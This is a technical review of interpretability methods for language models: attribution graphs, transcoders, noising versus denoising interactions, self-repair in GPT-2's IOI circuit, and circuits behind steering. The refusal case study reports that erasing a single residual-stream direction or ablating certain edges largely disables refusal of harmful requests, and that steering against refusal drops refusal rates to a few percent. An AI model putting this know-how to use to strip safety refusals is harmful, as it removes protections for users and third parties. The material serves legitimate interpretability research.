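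Cross-layer features make the paths shorter. For the capital-city analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the average path had 3.7 edges with a separate transcoder in each layer and 2.3 with a cross-layer one. The separate transcoders produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into features in layer 1. The merged graph is easier to read, but the original model may strengthen the signal layer by layer. With separate transcoders, Copenhagen and Denmark features also appeared to reinforce each other, and the cross-layer graph omits this.

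### Where the trace stops

Error nodes affect other nodes but have no incoming edges, so a trace can't go back past one. In the small example, let S be a token's embedding and suppose that an error node also raises M by 0.5. If M has no other inputs, the logit gets 0.3 directly from S, 0.2 from S through M, and 0.2 from the error node through M. The share that can be traced back to the embedding is 0.5 / 0.7, or 71%.

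This share is the replacement score, which *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines as the proportion of influence from the tokens to the answer that avoids error nodes. On one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues got 0.61 with the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with separate ones. Over 100 prompts, the method in *Cross-Layer TopK* averaged the highest score of four designs, though only 0.04 above a comparable version with separate transcoders. The trace can fail almost completely on unusual text. When Ameisen and colleagues traced the refusal of a malware request written in scrambled capitals and misspellings, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

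A good replacement score also doesn't mean that transcoders can replace all the model's MLPs at once. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compared transcoders with methods that keep a sparse set of the model's own neurons. The transcoders' reconstruction error was between those of two neuron-based versions, but their final predictions were much further from the original model's than those of any neuron-based version. Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoders did better than neurons, but they selected neurons simply by keeping activations above a cut-off, so neurons may be a stronger alternative than their comparison suggested.

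### Explaining where heads attend

Attribution graphs don't show why a head attends where it does, because the method freezes the attention weights. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from "Sally" features to the answer, but it doesn't show that the model attended to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. Path patching into the keys and queries of induction heads can test this, so Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their method is a step backwards here. Similarly, their graph for a multiple-choice question traces the answer "B" to the earlier "B" but doesn't explain how the model identified the correct option.

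Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this by splitting each attention score into contributions from features. If the residual stream at each of the two tokens is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢᵀ W vⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

Here aᵢ and uᵢ are the activation and direction of a feature at the query's token, bⱼ and vⱼ are the same for the key's token, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. When the name is "Aunt Mary Sue" and the prompt ends in "Aunt Mary", two kinds of feature pairs produce strong terms. "Mary" features in the query match "token after Mary" features in the key, and "name of an aunt or uncle" features match each other. The cross terms are weak, so these look like two separate reasons for the head to attend to "Sue".

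The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge. To avoid tracing every chain of heads between two distant features, they use SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, which limits each edge to one layer of heads. The disadvantage is that effects through the MLPs are no longer linear.

To test the explanation of "Aunt Sally", researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the keys at "Sally", and the model predicted generic names for aunts instead. They had to do this in roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. When they froze the attention of the other heads, changing fewer than half as many heads was enough, which suggests that other heads normally compensate. The method explains the score for each token, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of competing tokens, and researchers still have to look for important competitors by hand.

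*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also splits attention scores into interpretable parts, and measures how much of each score remains unexplained. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead changes the model, training GPT-2 further so that its heads attend to fewer tokens. Accounting for 90% of an edge then took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer token pairs on average. The resulting graphs are simpler, but they describe the retrained model and may not apply to the original GPT-2.

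### Checking traced paths in the original model

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so researchers have to test its paths in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues change a feature's activation, calculate how this changes the MLP outputs over a range of layers, and hold those outputs at their new values while the rest of the original model runs. They keep the attention weights frozen, so the test can't detect effects that depend on changes in where heads attend.

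If the graph contains a path A → B → C → answer, suppressing A will almost certainly suppress B, because the experiment adds A's change along the same directions used to calculate the edge from A to B. It is more informative to check whether C and the answer also change.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for "36+59=" has one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit pathway, left the size pathways mostly intact, and changed the answer from 95 to 98. The new last digit matches 9 + 9 = 18, as if the model had used the remaining digit twice. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but it gave 91. The experiment is better evidence that the pathways are separate than it is for any exact account of the arithmetic.

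For a broader check, Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how much the later features changed. The rank correlation between the graph's influence scores and the measured changes was 0.72. This correlation is good evidence that the graphs identify which features affect which, but it doesn't measure the proportion of paths that are correct. It also doesn't test whether the graphs distinguish increases from decreases, because both quantities are absolute values.

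They then made the same change in the local replacement model and the original and compared the results layer by layer. One layer later, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The normalised squared error was already about 0.4, and the differences grew considerably over further layers, so short paths in an attribution graph are more reliable than long ones. Larger transcoders reconstruct the MLPs better, but they did slightly worse on this test.

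The tests of individual explanations are more lenient. Researchers usually change a whole group of similar features, and often have to set them to a negative multiple of their normal activation to change the answer. They also tend to report the layer range with the largest effect. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, however, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects, so they could not have chosen the groups to fit the results.

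### Disrupting high-flow paths in a vision transformer

Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested many paths at once in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, a study of how CLIP, a model that matches images with text, recognises abstract concepts in icons, such as "angry" in a picture of a face and fire. They trained a transcoder for each layer and traced the positive edges back from the correct label. The label starts with a flow of 1, and each node passes its flow back to its inputs in proportion to their edge weights. If the label's only positive edges come from two features and have weights of 0.3 and 0.2, those features receive flows of 0.6 and 0.4.

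The researchers ranked the paths by flow and added random noise to the features on those that carried the most. At the second-highest of four noise levels, disrupting features that carried 50% of the flow raised the negative log probability of the right label by more than 2, which means the label's probability fell roughly sevenfold. At the highest noise level, the increase was between 1.45 and 3.40, depending on how much of the flow they disrupted. Adding the same noise to an equal number of random features outside the circuit raised the negative log probability by at most 0.0058.

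The contrast is large, but the control matched only the number of features and the noise level, so the random features may have been much less active. The noise also affected every path through a chosen feature, including paths with little flow. The experiment therefore shows that features on high-flow paths matter, but it does not isolate the paths as path patching would.

Ding and colleagues also tried keeping only the circuit, but this did about as badly as removing all the features, so the circuit wasn't sufficient. Restoring the most active 3% of the features outside it brought the label's score back to 50% of its original value, and restoring 4% brought it back to 98%. Restoring the same features alongside a random circuit of the same size did not bring the score back. The traced features seem to be necessary, but the method missed a small group of others that the model also needs.

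### Use on larger models

Lindsey and colleagues applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, using a transcoder with 30 million features. In one example, the model completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". The graph traced "rabbit" back to features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Suppressing these features and activating one for "green" changed the final word's probability only when the researchers did it at the line break. This is strong evidence that the model had chosen a likely rhyme in advance. The researchers found such features in about half of the poems they examined. They can't tell whether the model didn't plan in the other poems or the transcoder lacks the relevant features.

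Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight about a quarter of the time across all kinds of prompts. This estimate is their own judgement, and the published examples come from the successes.

Training the transcoder takes a large part of the computing time. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, while one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844 hours. Anthropic has released an open-source library for producing the graphs, and researchers now apply the method to a range of open models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses the library to study planning and traces at most the 7,500 most influential features for each graph, partly to save memory. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language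 Models* (2026) extends the graphs to images in Gemma-3-4b-it, and human experts derive the final circuits. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* includes graphs for Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs.

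## When the effects of paths do not add up

Suppose two paths reach the output, carrying signals p and q, each of which is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt. If the output is p + q, noising p lowers the output by 1 and denoising p raises it by 1, so the two effects are the same size. If the output is the product of the signals, or the larger of the two, the two effects differ in size.

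| Output | Loss from noising p | Gain from denoising p | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| p + q | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| p × q | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| max(p, q) | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Heimersheim and Nanda call structures like the product, which needs both signals, AND gates, and structures like the maximum, which needs only one, OR gates. Their "Nobel Peace" example contains an AND gate, and a head with a backup resembles an OR gate. The last column, the noising effect minus the denoising effect, measures how much the importance of p depends on q.

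### Noising equals denoising plus an interaction

Vaidyanathan and colleagues apply the same subtraction to any component M of a transformer. They call everything that goes around M the bypass. For an attention head, this consists of the skip connection and the other heads in the same layer. Write Y(clean, M(cf)) for the output when the model runs on the clean prompt but M has its counterfactual value. Then

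noising = Y(clean) − Y(clean, M(cf))

denoising = Y(cf, M(clean)) − Y(cf)

interaction = Y(clean) − Y(clean, M(cf)) − Y(cf, M(clean)) + Y(cf)

and noising = denoising + interaction. Both experiments make the same change to M, but the bypass carries clean values in the first and counterfactual values in the second. The "pure" effect that denoising measures is pure only in the sense that the bypass stays at its counterfactual value, so it too describes M in one particular setting.

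They also prove a limit on the size of the interaction:

|interaction| ≤ ‖change in M‖ × ‖change in bypass‖ × maximum curvature

The first two factors are how far M and the bypass each move between the two prompts. The third is the largest second derivative of the output, in any direction, over the residual stream values between the four runs. For p × q, all three factors are 1, and the interaction reaches the limit. If the later layers are linear in this region, the third factor is zero and there is no interaction, however different the prompts are.

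The distances help explain why the problem barely shows up in some studies. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads in GPT-2 small by noising and again by denoising. On the IOI task, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.919 when the counterfactual prompt swapped the two names, and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. With unrelated names in GPT-2 medium, the correlation was only 0.15. For subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ in a single word, the correlation in GPT-2 small was 0.996.

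Using a replacement prompt close to the original reduces the interaction, partly because it hides components. Swapping the names still leaves a repeated name in the sentence, so this changes little for the heads that detect repetition. Noising ranks none of the four Induction Heads in the top 26 when the names are swapped, but it ranks one of them, head 5.5, second in the whole model when the replacement prompt has three unrelated names.

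Researchers often benchmark circuit-finding methods on transformers built with Tracr, a compiler that turns a known program into model weights. Tracr stores each variable in a separate part of the residual stream, so the effects of different components usually add. In 99 of 129 such models, the interaction was practically zero for every component and every pair of inputs. A method can therefore do well on these models and still fail on a trained model.

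### Interactions in the IOI circuit

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured every head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts, with three unrelated names in the counterfactual. These six heads show the main patterns:

| Head | Group | Denoising | Interaction | Noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name Mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 |
| 9.6 | Name Mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| 10.10 | Backup Name Mover | +0.481 | −0.368 | +0.113 |
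| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 |
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 |

Head 9.9 has the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads. Its clean output contains "Mary", so it raises the logit of "Mary" even in a sentence about Alice, Bob and Charlie. In a clean run, other heads make up for most of its absence, and it ranks only twelfth by noising. Noising also makes head 9.6 look harmful, although path patching to the logits had identified it as one of the heads that copy the answer.

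The S-Inhibition and Induction Heads show the opposite pattern. They supply information about where "John" first occurred, which is useless in a run where the prompt contains no "Mary" to copy. Ranking heads by denoising puts only one of the nine Previous Token, Duplicate Token and Induction Heads in the top 26, while ranking them by noising puts all nine there. These figures are averages over prompts that differ a lot, and for 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect is larger than its mean.

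The same arithmetic extends to sets of components. If a researcher noises A and B together, the joint effect is

effect of A and B = effect of A + effect of B + cross-interaction of A and B

The cross-interaction also equals the change in A's effect when B is set to its counterfactual value. Its sign is easy to confuse with that of the interaction above. For max(p, q), noising either signal alone leaves the output unchanged and noising both lowers it by 1, so the cross-interaction is +1, while the interaction in the first table is −1. For p × q, the cross-interaction is −1. With more than two components, there is a term for every group of two or more.

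These terms can be large. Giving all 144 heads their counterfactual outputs lowers the logit difference by 3.68. Doing this to only the 26 heads in the circuit lowers it more, by 4.75. This smaller set caused the larger drop in 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs.

Only attention heads move information between tokens, and both prompts end in the same word, so replacing every head's output gives the model's prediction for the counterfactual prompt, which should favour neither name on average. Ablating only the circuit moves the prediction about 1.1 further, so the remaining heads must push the model towards "John". Yet ablating those heads while the circuit is intact reduces the model's preference for the correct name by 1.44, so they normally help. The cross-interaction between the circuit and the other heads is −2.52, and 4.75 + 1.44 − 2.52 equals the joint effect of 3.68, apart from rounding.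 Whether the heads outside the circuit help or hurt therefore depends on what the circuit is doing.

Pairs of heads are easier to interpret. All 36 pairs of an S-Inhibition Head with a Previous Token, Duplicate Token or Induction Head have a negative cross-interaction, as expected if the S-Inhibition Heads depend on the other heads for the position of "John". All eight pairs of an S-Inhibition Head with a Negative Name Mover have a positive cross-interaction. For instance, the harm from head 10.7 falls from 1.25 to 0.62 without head 8.6.

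### Backup heads and self-repair

Self-repair occurs when other components partly make up for an ablated one. Wang and colleagues found the first well-known case in the backup heads of the IOI circuit. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described similar compensation between whole layers of a larger model and named it the Hydra effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite that paper for the estimate that backups replace about 70% of the original component's contribution.

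Later work found several mechanisms behind self-repair. In 2023, McDougall and colleagues showed that head 10.7 lowers the logit of whatever token the model is about to predict. Ablating the Name Movers weakens the prediction of "Mary", so head 10.7 subtracts less from that logit. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda attributed part of self-repair to layer normalisation, and part to a few MLP neurons that counteract an earlier head and do so less when it is ablated. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

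In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the IOI backups in more detail. Removing the three Name Movers reduced the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To test whether this rise kept the drop small, they removed the Name Movers and froze the backups at their normal outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response does limit the drop. This test is better evidence than the rise alone, because later heads could have cancelled the rise.

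Not all eight backup heads respond when the Name Movers are removed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four that most resemble Name Movers (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) have about the same noising effect whether or not the Name Movers are present. The effect of head 10.2, however, grows from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 goes from harming the answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. These two heads account for about four fifths of the total gain across all eight. The name "Backup Name Mover" is therefore partly misleading, because most of the heads that copy names like a Name Mover don't compensate when the Name Movers are removed.

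Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divide self-repair into three parts: suppressive heads subtracting less, other components adding more, and the change in the final normalisation. They zeroed the outputs of ten heads in GPT-2 XL that retrieve the right name, and the rest of the model restored 0.97 logits. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 logits of this, the other components for 0.51, and normalisation for 0.14.

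Gupta and colleagues also compared six sizes of Pythia, a family of models trained on the same data in the same order. To make the damage comparable, they looked at how each model responds to losing 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The 410-million-parameter model restored 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost, while the 12-billion-parameter model ended up 0.38 logits worse off. One reason is that the small model normally suppresses the right name by about 1.1 logits and the large one by 0.2, so the small model has more suppression to release. Backups still matter in the large model, though. In a separate experiment with a slightly larger deficit, the heads outside the ablated and suppressing groups added only 0.07 logits in total, but freezing the ones that responded most increased the harm by about 0.30. Gupta and colleagues suggest that opposing changes cancel in the total, but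 they haven't tested this.

### The counterweight account

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the components that seem to compensate for an ablation already counteract the ablated component in the intact model. On their account, the ablation only removes what these components were counteracting, so the apparent repair is not repair.

In the earlier example with b = −a and y = 3a + b, ablating A by changing a from 1 to 0 lowers the output by 2, because A adds 3 directly and subtracts 1 through B. B computes −a before and after the ablation, and the two paths don't interact because the model is linear. But a researcher who knew only that A adds 3 directly might wrongly conclude that B had repaired a third of the damage.

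An ordinary ablation compares only two states, so it can't show whether a component switches on or responds in proportion. Ahmad and colleagues therefore change the signal by degrees, which they call doses. Their main task is to judge whether a statement is true or false, in versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each true statement has a false partner that differs only in the claimed fact. In each model, they first identified a core of one or two neurons that carries 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. They then set each core neuron's activation to

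a(λ) = midpoint + (λ / 2) × (clean value − partner's value)

where the midpoint is halfway between the two values. If a neuron's activation is 3 on the clean statement and 1 on its partner, a dose of λ = 1 gives 3, λ = 0 gives 2 and λ = −1 gives 1. Zero ablation corresponds to λ = −2 here, which is far beyond the partner's value. Because the dose depends on both activations, zero ablation delivers a different dose for each pair of statements.

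At each dose, the researchers measured what a later neuron, or a similar small unit, contributes to the verdict. They replaced its activation with the one from the partner statement, where the core had the mirror-image dose −λ, and recorded how much support for the right verdict the model lost. They then fitted a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the contribution that doesn't depend on the core, and γ is the slope. If γ is negative, the unit contributes more as the core's signal weakens, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. If γ is positive, they call the unit a relay. In the example with b = −a, the formula for B is E(λ) = −λ.

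Of the 81 units that the core can affect, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had a slope reliably different from zero. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at λ = ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. One counterweight in Gemma 2 lowers support for the right verdict by about 2.1 in the intact model. When the core has its partner's value, the same neuron raises that support by about 1.1, because the core now increases support for the wrong verdict and the neuron still counteracts the core.

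The researchers repeated the experiment on IOI in GPT-2 small, with heads 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and the two names swapped in the partner prompt. Seven of the ten later heads they tested followed the line, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 had a slope of −0.886, seven times as steep as the next steepest. Head 11.10 had a curved response, which became almost straight once they added 10.7 to the core. The count of seven depends somewhat on the analysis. All ten heads follow the line if the researchers use the same reference convention as in the true-or-false task, but two of the seven no longer do if they leave the clean run out of the fit.

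This is good evidence against a backup that waits for a failure and then switches on. It is weaker evidence that every case of self-repair is the release of an existing opposition. Consider the OR gate again, with output max(p, q), and treat p as the core. At dose λ, p is (1 + λ)/2. The output is 1 with q and (1 + λ)/2 without it, so q contributes

E(λ) = 1 − (1 + λ)/2 = ½ − ½λ

This is a straight line with a negative slope, so q counts as a counterweight, even though it is a redundant backup that contributes nothing in the intact model and never opposes p. The slope alone can't distinguish the two explanations, but the contribution at λ = 1 can, since it is −1 for b = −a and 0 for the OR gate. The counterweight in Gemma 2 clearly passes this test, as does head 10.7. But Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that heads 10.0, 10.2, 10.10 and 11.9, four of the seven counterweights on IOI, help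 the answer in the intact model. They used different counterfactual prompts, so the comparison isn't exact.

The straight line is also only an approximation, since the responses level off beyond the partner's value. In the true-or-false task, a quadratic curve predicted the responses at held-out doses considerably better, though adding the quadratic term hardly changed the slopes.

Ahmad and colleagues do not establish how the response arises. The later units may compute different values because their inputs have changed, or the components after them may process their outputs differently. They ruled out the final normalisation as the main cause, since it explained at most 4.5% of the change in the three neurons they checked. This result applies to swapping values and may not hold for deletion, which is more likely to shrink the residual stream. Freezing the components after a unit, as path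 patching does, would help to separate the two remaining possibilities.

Gong and colleagues' freezing experiment doesn't distinguish between the accounts either, because holding a component at its normal output would prevent it both from reducing an existing opposing effect and from starting to act as a backup.

### Scoring one path at a time

A path's score depends on the other paths in the same way that a component's score depends on its bypass. The two-layer network used to explain treeified graphs has f₀(x) = 2x, f₁(z) = z², a clean input of 1 and a counterfactual input of 0. Its output falls from 12 to 0 when all four paths change together. Scoring the paths one at a time gives different totals:

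| Path | Loss from noising | Gain from denoising |
|---|---|---|
| Skips both layers | 1 | 1 |
| Through f₀ only | 2 | 2 |
| Through f₁ only | 5 | 1 |
| Through f₀ and f₁ | 8 | 4 |
| Sum of the four scores | 16 | 8 |
| All four paths together | 12 | 12 |

Both paths through f₁ enter the same square, so they have an interaction of 4. Noising counts this interaction twice, once for each path, and denoising leaves it out. The scores therefore don't add up, even though path patching isolates each path perfectly here. Anyone who claims that "this path accounts for two thirds of the behaviour" needs to say what the other paths carried during the test.

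Redundant paths are a more serious problem for searches, because noising them one at a time can give each a score near zero. GPT-2 small shows partial redundancy of this kind when it completes a range of years with a later year. Ablating the second MLP lowers the score by 0.374 and ablating the third lowers it by 0.517, but ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects.

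Some backup components cannot be detected by any method that examines the intact model one component at a time. Suppose that component P outputs 1, components B and N both output 0.9, and the model's output is max(P, B). B and N have the same activation, removing either one leaves the output unchanged, and the gradient for both is zero. If P is removed, B determines the output and N still has no effect. Gong and colleagues prove the general result and propose measuring each candidate's effect with and without a known set of primary components, then ranking candidates by how much their effect grows when those components are removed. The number of measurements grows only in proportion to the number of candidates, because the method does not test every combination.

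With the three Name Movers as the known set, a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model reached 67%. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave about 40%, so the result depends on removing the right heads. The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. In tests on four types of mechanism, the ranking agreed with direct measurements of repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method also requires researchers to know the primary components already. They could apply the same idea to paths by patching a known path and then retesting the others.

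### Reporting interaction instead of removing it

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should report the interaction as a finding. Removing it means ranking components by denoising alone, which would discard most of the heads that detect the repeated name. Using more similar prompts shrinks the interaction but misses the same heads. Reporting it takes little extra computation. A study that has already noised every component needs only one more patched run per component to get the denoising effect, plus an unpatched run on each counterfactual prompt. If a component's noising and denoising effects differ greatly, readers can tell that its importance depends on the rest of the model.

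The proposal is sensible, but the interaction value is hard to interpret by itself. Induction Heads and Negative Name Movers both have positive interactions, for unrelated reasons. A negative interaction is supposed to indicate redundancy, yet three of the backup heads with negative interactions do not have a larger effect when the Name Movers are removed.

A small interaction doesn't guarantee that a component acts independently, either. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest that the measure can identify cases where conclusions are safe without testing combinations, but head 11.2 in their data is a counterexample. Its interaction with the rest of the model is only +0.002, yet ablating the Name Movers changes its effect by 0.60 and reverses the effect's direction. The interaction compares the head's effect when everything else is clean with its effect when everything else is counterfactual,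 and the two are nearly the same. Detecting this kind of dependence requires ablating groups of components, which the researcher has to choose.

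## Case studies: refusal, sycophancy and two-step reasoning

Many attempts to control a language model's behaviour use a direction in the residual stream. Researchers find one for refusal by subtracting the stream's average over harmless requests from its average over harmful ones. If v is that difference scaled to length 1 and h is the stream at some layer and token, then z = v · h measures how far h points along v. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that setting z to zero at every layer and token largely stopped chat models from refusing harmful requests, while adding the vector, which is called steering, made them refuse harmless ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) qualifies this result by finding that different kinds of refusal have distinct directions, although steering along any of them has a similar effect. Steering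 also works for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily.

These are results about sites. They show that the behaviour responds to a change in the direction, but the unmodified model may produce the behaviour by another route. Suppose the output is

y = u + max(0, z − 3)

and both u and z rise from 0 to 1 on prompts that trigger the behaviour. The output then rises from 0 to 1 entirely through u, because z never reaches 3. A researcher who adds 4 to z on a prompt where both are 0 also gets y = 1, but through a path that the model doesn't normally use.

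Real steering vectors can be this large. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) steered a Qwen model to put verbs in the past tense and a Llama model to translate English into Spanish. The vectors that worked were respectively 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the stream on a prompt with correct examples and on one with shuffled examples. When scaled down to the size of that difference, they had little effect. Replacing the final token's activation with its natural value at the steering layer alone gave less than 2% of the effect of replacing it at that layer and all later ones. Perhaps the later layers normally bring most of the information to that token. The researchers chose settings in which steering worked well, so the results don't show how common this mismatch is.

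### The paths that carry refusal steering

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced refusal steering through Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They compared two runs on the same text, one with the steering vector added and one without. They used EAP-IG to score the edges after the steering layer at each response token where the two runs favour different words. Keeping the steered values on 8% to 11% of the edges recovered 85% of the effect, while keeping them on all the other edges recovered almost none.

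In two of the models, the researchers also obtained steering vectors in three different ways. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but any two of their circuits shared about 90% or more of the smaller circuit's edges. Each circuit could carry the steering effect of the other two vectors, while random circuits twice the size recovered less than 10% of the effect.

Freezing every attention score at its level without steering blocks all paths through the heads' queries and keys. This made steering only 8.83% less effective on average, compared with 64% for freezing the value vectors. The steering vector therefore acts mainly by changing what the heads copy rather than where they attend, a distinction that patching whole heads could not have shown.

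Cheng and colleagues tested only one trait, at one layer per model. They did not examine the MLPs in detail, although removing the steering vector's direct effect on them made steering 45% less effective. They also looked only at responses that steering had changed. All of these measurements come from steered models, so we can't tell from them how the same models refuse without steering.

### Producing a direction and transmitting it

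Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, studied that question in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They split the model at the layer where they measured the direction and searched each part separately with EAP-IG. The reconstruction circuit is the set of earlier edges that produce the coordinate along that direction, and the transmission circuit is the set of later edges that carry a steering change to the output.

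The next table gives two scores for each circuit. The first is faithfulness, the share of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs that the circuit keeps on its own. The second is the share that disappears when only the circuit gets corrupted values. All the circuits are connected, so each edge lies on a complete route from the starting point to the target.

| Circuit | Edges | Possible edges | Kept by the circuit alone | Lost without the circuit |
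|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, reconstruction | 699 | 260,956 | 98.84% | 93.90% |
| Refusal, transmission | 8,000 | 194,117 | 87.05% | 99.69% |
| Sycophancy, reconstruction (prompt direction) | 16,451 | 260,956 | 101.3% | 87.4% |
| Sycophancy, reconstruction (response direction) | 14,656 | 471,191 | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| Sycophancy, transmission (response direction) | 2,998 | 70,157 | 91.63% | 99.68% |

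For the refusal reconstruction circuit, the clean run is the model's normal run on a harmful prompt, and the corrupted run uses the same prompt with the refusal direction erased at every layer. The circuit's 699 edges, 0.27% of the total, are therefore enough to rebuild the coordinate after the erasure. They don't show how the model recognises a harmful request, because both runs contain whatever the erasure leaves intact.

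### Restoring one number per token

The researchers then tested whether refusal depends on the coordinate itself. They took a separate set, the 3,000 highest-scoring edges from the same ranking, which don't have to form complete routes. Ablating these edges lowered the log-odds of refusal at the end of the prompt from 4.943 to −9.734. Ablating three random sets of edges left the log-odds between 4.55 and 4.70. With the 3,000 edges still ablated, the researchers restored only the clean coordinate at layer 15, one number for each token of the prompt. The log-odds rose to 4.099, which recovers

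(4.099 + 9.734) / (4.943 + 9.734) = 94.2%

of the loss. Restoring the whole residual stream at that layer recovered all of it, as it must.

This is good evidence that the later layers use the coordinate. But these edges were chosen for their effect on the coordinate, so much of the damage from ablating them was likely to pass through it. The percentage also depends on the state of the rest of the model. Removing the coordinate at layer 15 from an otherwise normal run lowers the log-odds by 9.0, while restoring it in the ablated run raises them by 13.8. The gap may come partly from changing the coordinate by different amounts and partly from its interaction with the rest of the model, so the coordinate doesn't carry a fixed 94.2% of refusal.

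The edges also affect the text the model writes. On 64 harmful prompts, the model normally refused 93.8% of the time. It refused 20.3% of the time with the 3,000 edges ablated, and 95.3% when only those edges kept their clean values.

The transmission circuit passed a similar test. Steering against refusal lowered the refusal rate from 98.44% to 3.13%, and to 9.38% when the change could travel only through the circuit's 8,000 edges. Steering had no effect when the change could travel only through a random circuit of the same size. Blocking the 8,000 edges during steering returned the refusal rate to 98.44%, while blocking the random edges left it at 7.81%. These controls show that the circuit carries the steering effect. To find out whether normal refusal also depends on the circuit, a researcher would have to ablate the same edges in an unsteered run.

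### Two stages or one search

Dividing the model at the direction also produced a smaller circuit for refusal as a whole. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu joined the 699-edge circuit to a new downstream circuit of 10,000 edges, which they found by erasing the direction instead of steering with it. They compared the combined circuit with one found by searching directly from input to output, using the same corrupted run and measure of refusal.

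| Circuit | Edges | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two stages | 10,699 | 85.61% |
| Direct search, highest-scoring edges | 10,699 | 71.10% |
| Direct search, connected | 21,605 | 86.50% |

When the model wrote full responses, it refused 90.63% of harmful prompts with only the two-stage circuit intact and 51.56% with only the direct circuit of equal size intact. The normal model refused 98.44%, and the model with the direction erased refused 31.25%.

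The researchers created the corrupted run for this comparison by erasing the refusal direction, which probably favours a method built around that direction. The two-stage circuit also passes the whole layer-15 state from its first part to its second, so the result doesn't show that one coordinate is enough to connect them. The researchers did not run the same comparison for sycophancy.

### Sycophancy has a compact steering route

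To study sycophancy, the researchers gave the model paired instructions, one asking for sycophantic answers and one for the opposite. They measured one direction at the end of the prompt in layer 15, and another averaged over the response in layer 20. Steering with the prompt direction closed 54.5% of the gap in behaviour between the two instructions, the response direction closed 21.0%, and both together closed 74.9%.

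The transmission circuit for the response direction has only 2,998 edges but carries almost all of the steering effect. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored the responses for sycophancy from 0 to 100. Full steering lowered the average score from 80.2 to 38.7, and steering through only the circuit's edges lowered it to 39.4. Steering through a connected random circuit left it at 79.7. Removing the 2,998 edges during full steering returned the score to 80.0.

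Producing the coordinate takes a much larger circuit. For the response direction, even 14,656 edges did not reach the required 85% faithfulness. The 3,000 highest-scoring edges recovered 97.9% of the coordinate, but they included edges next to the target and did not form complete routes from the input.

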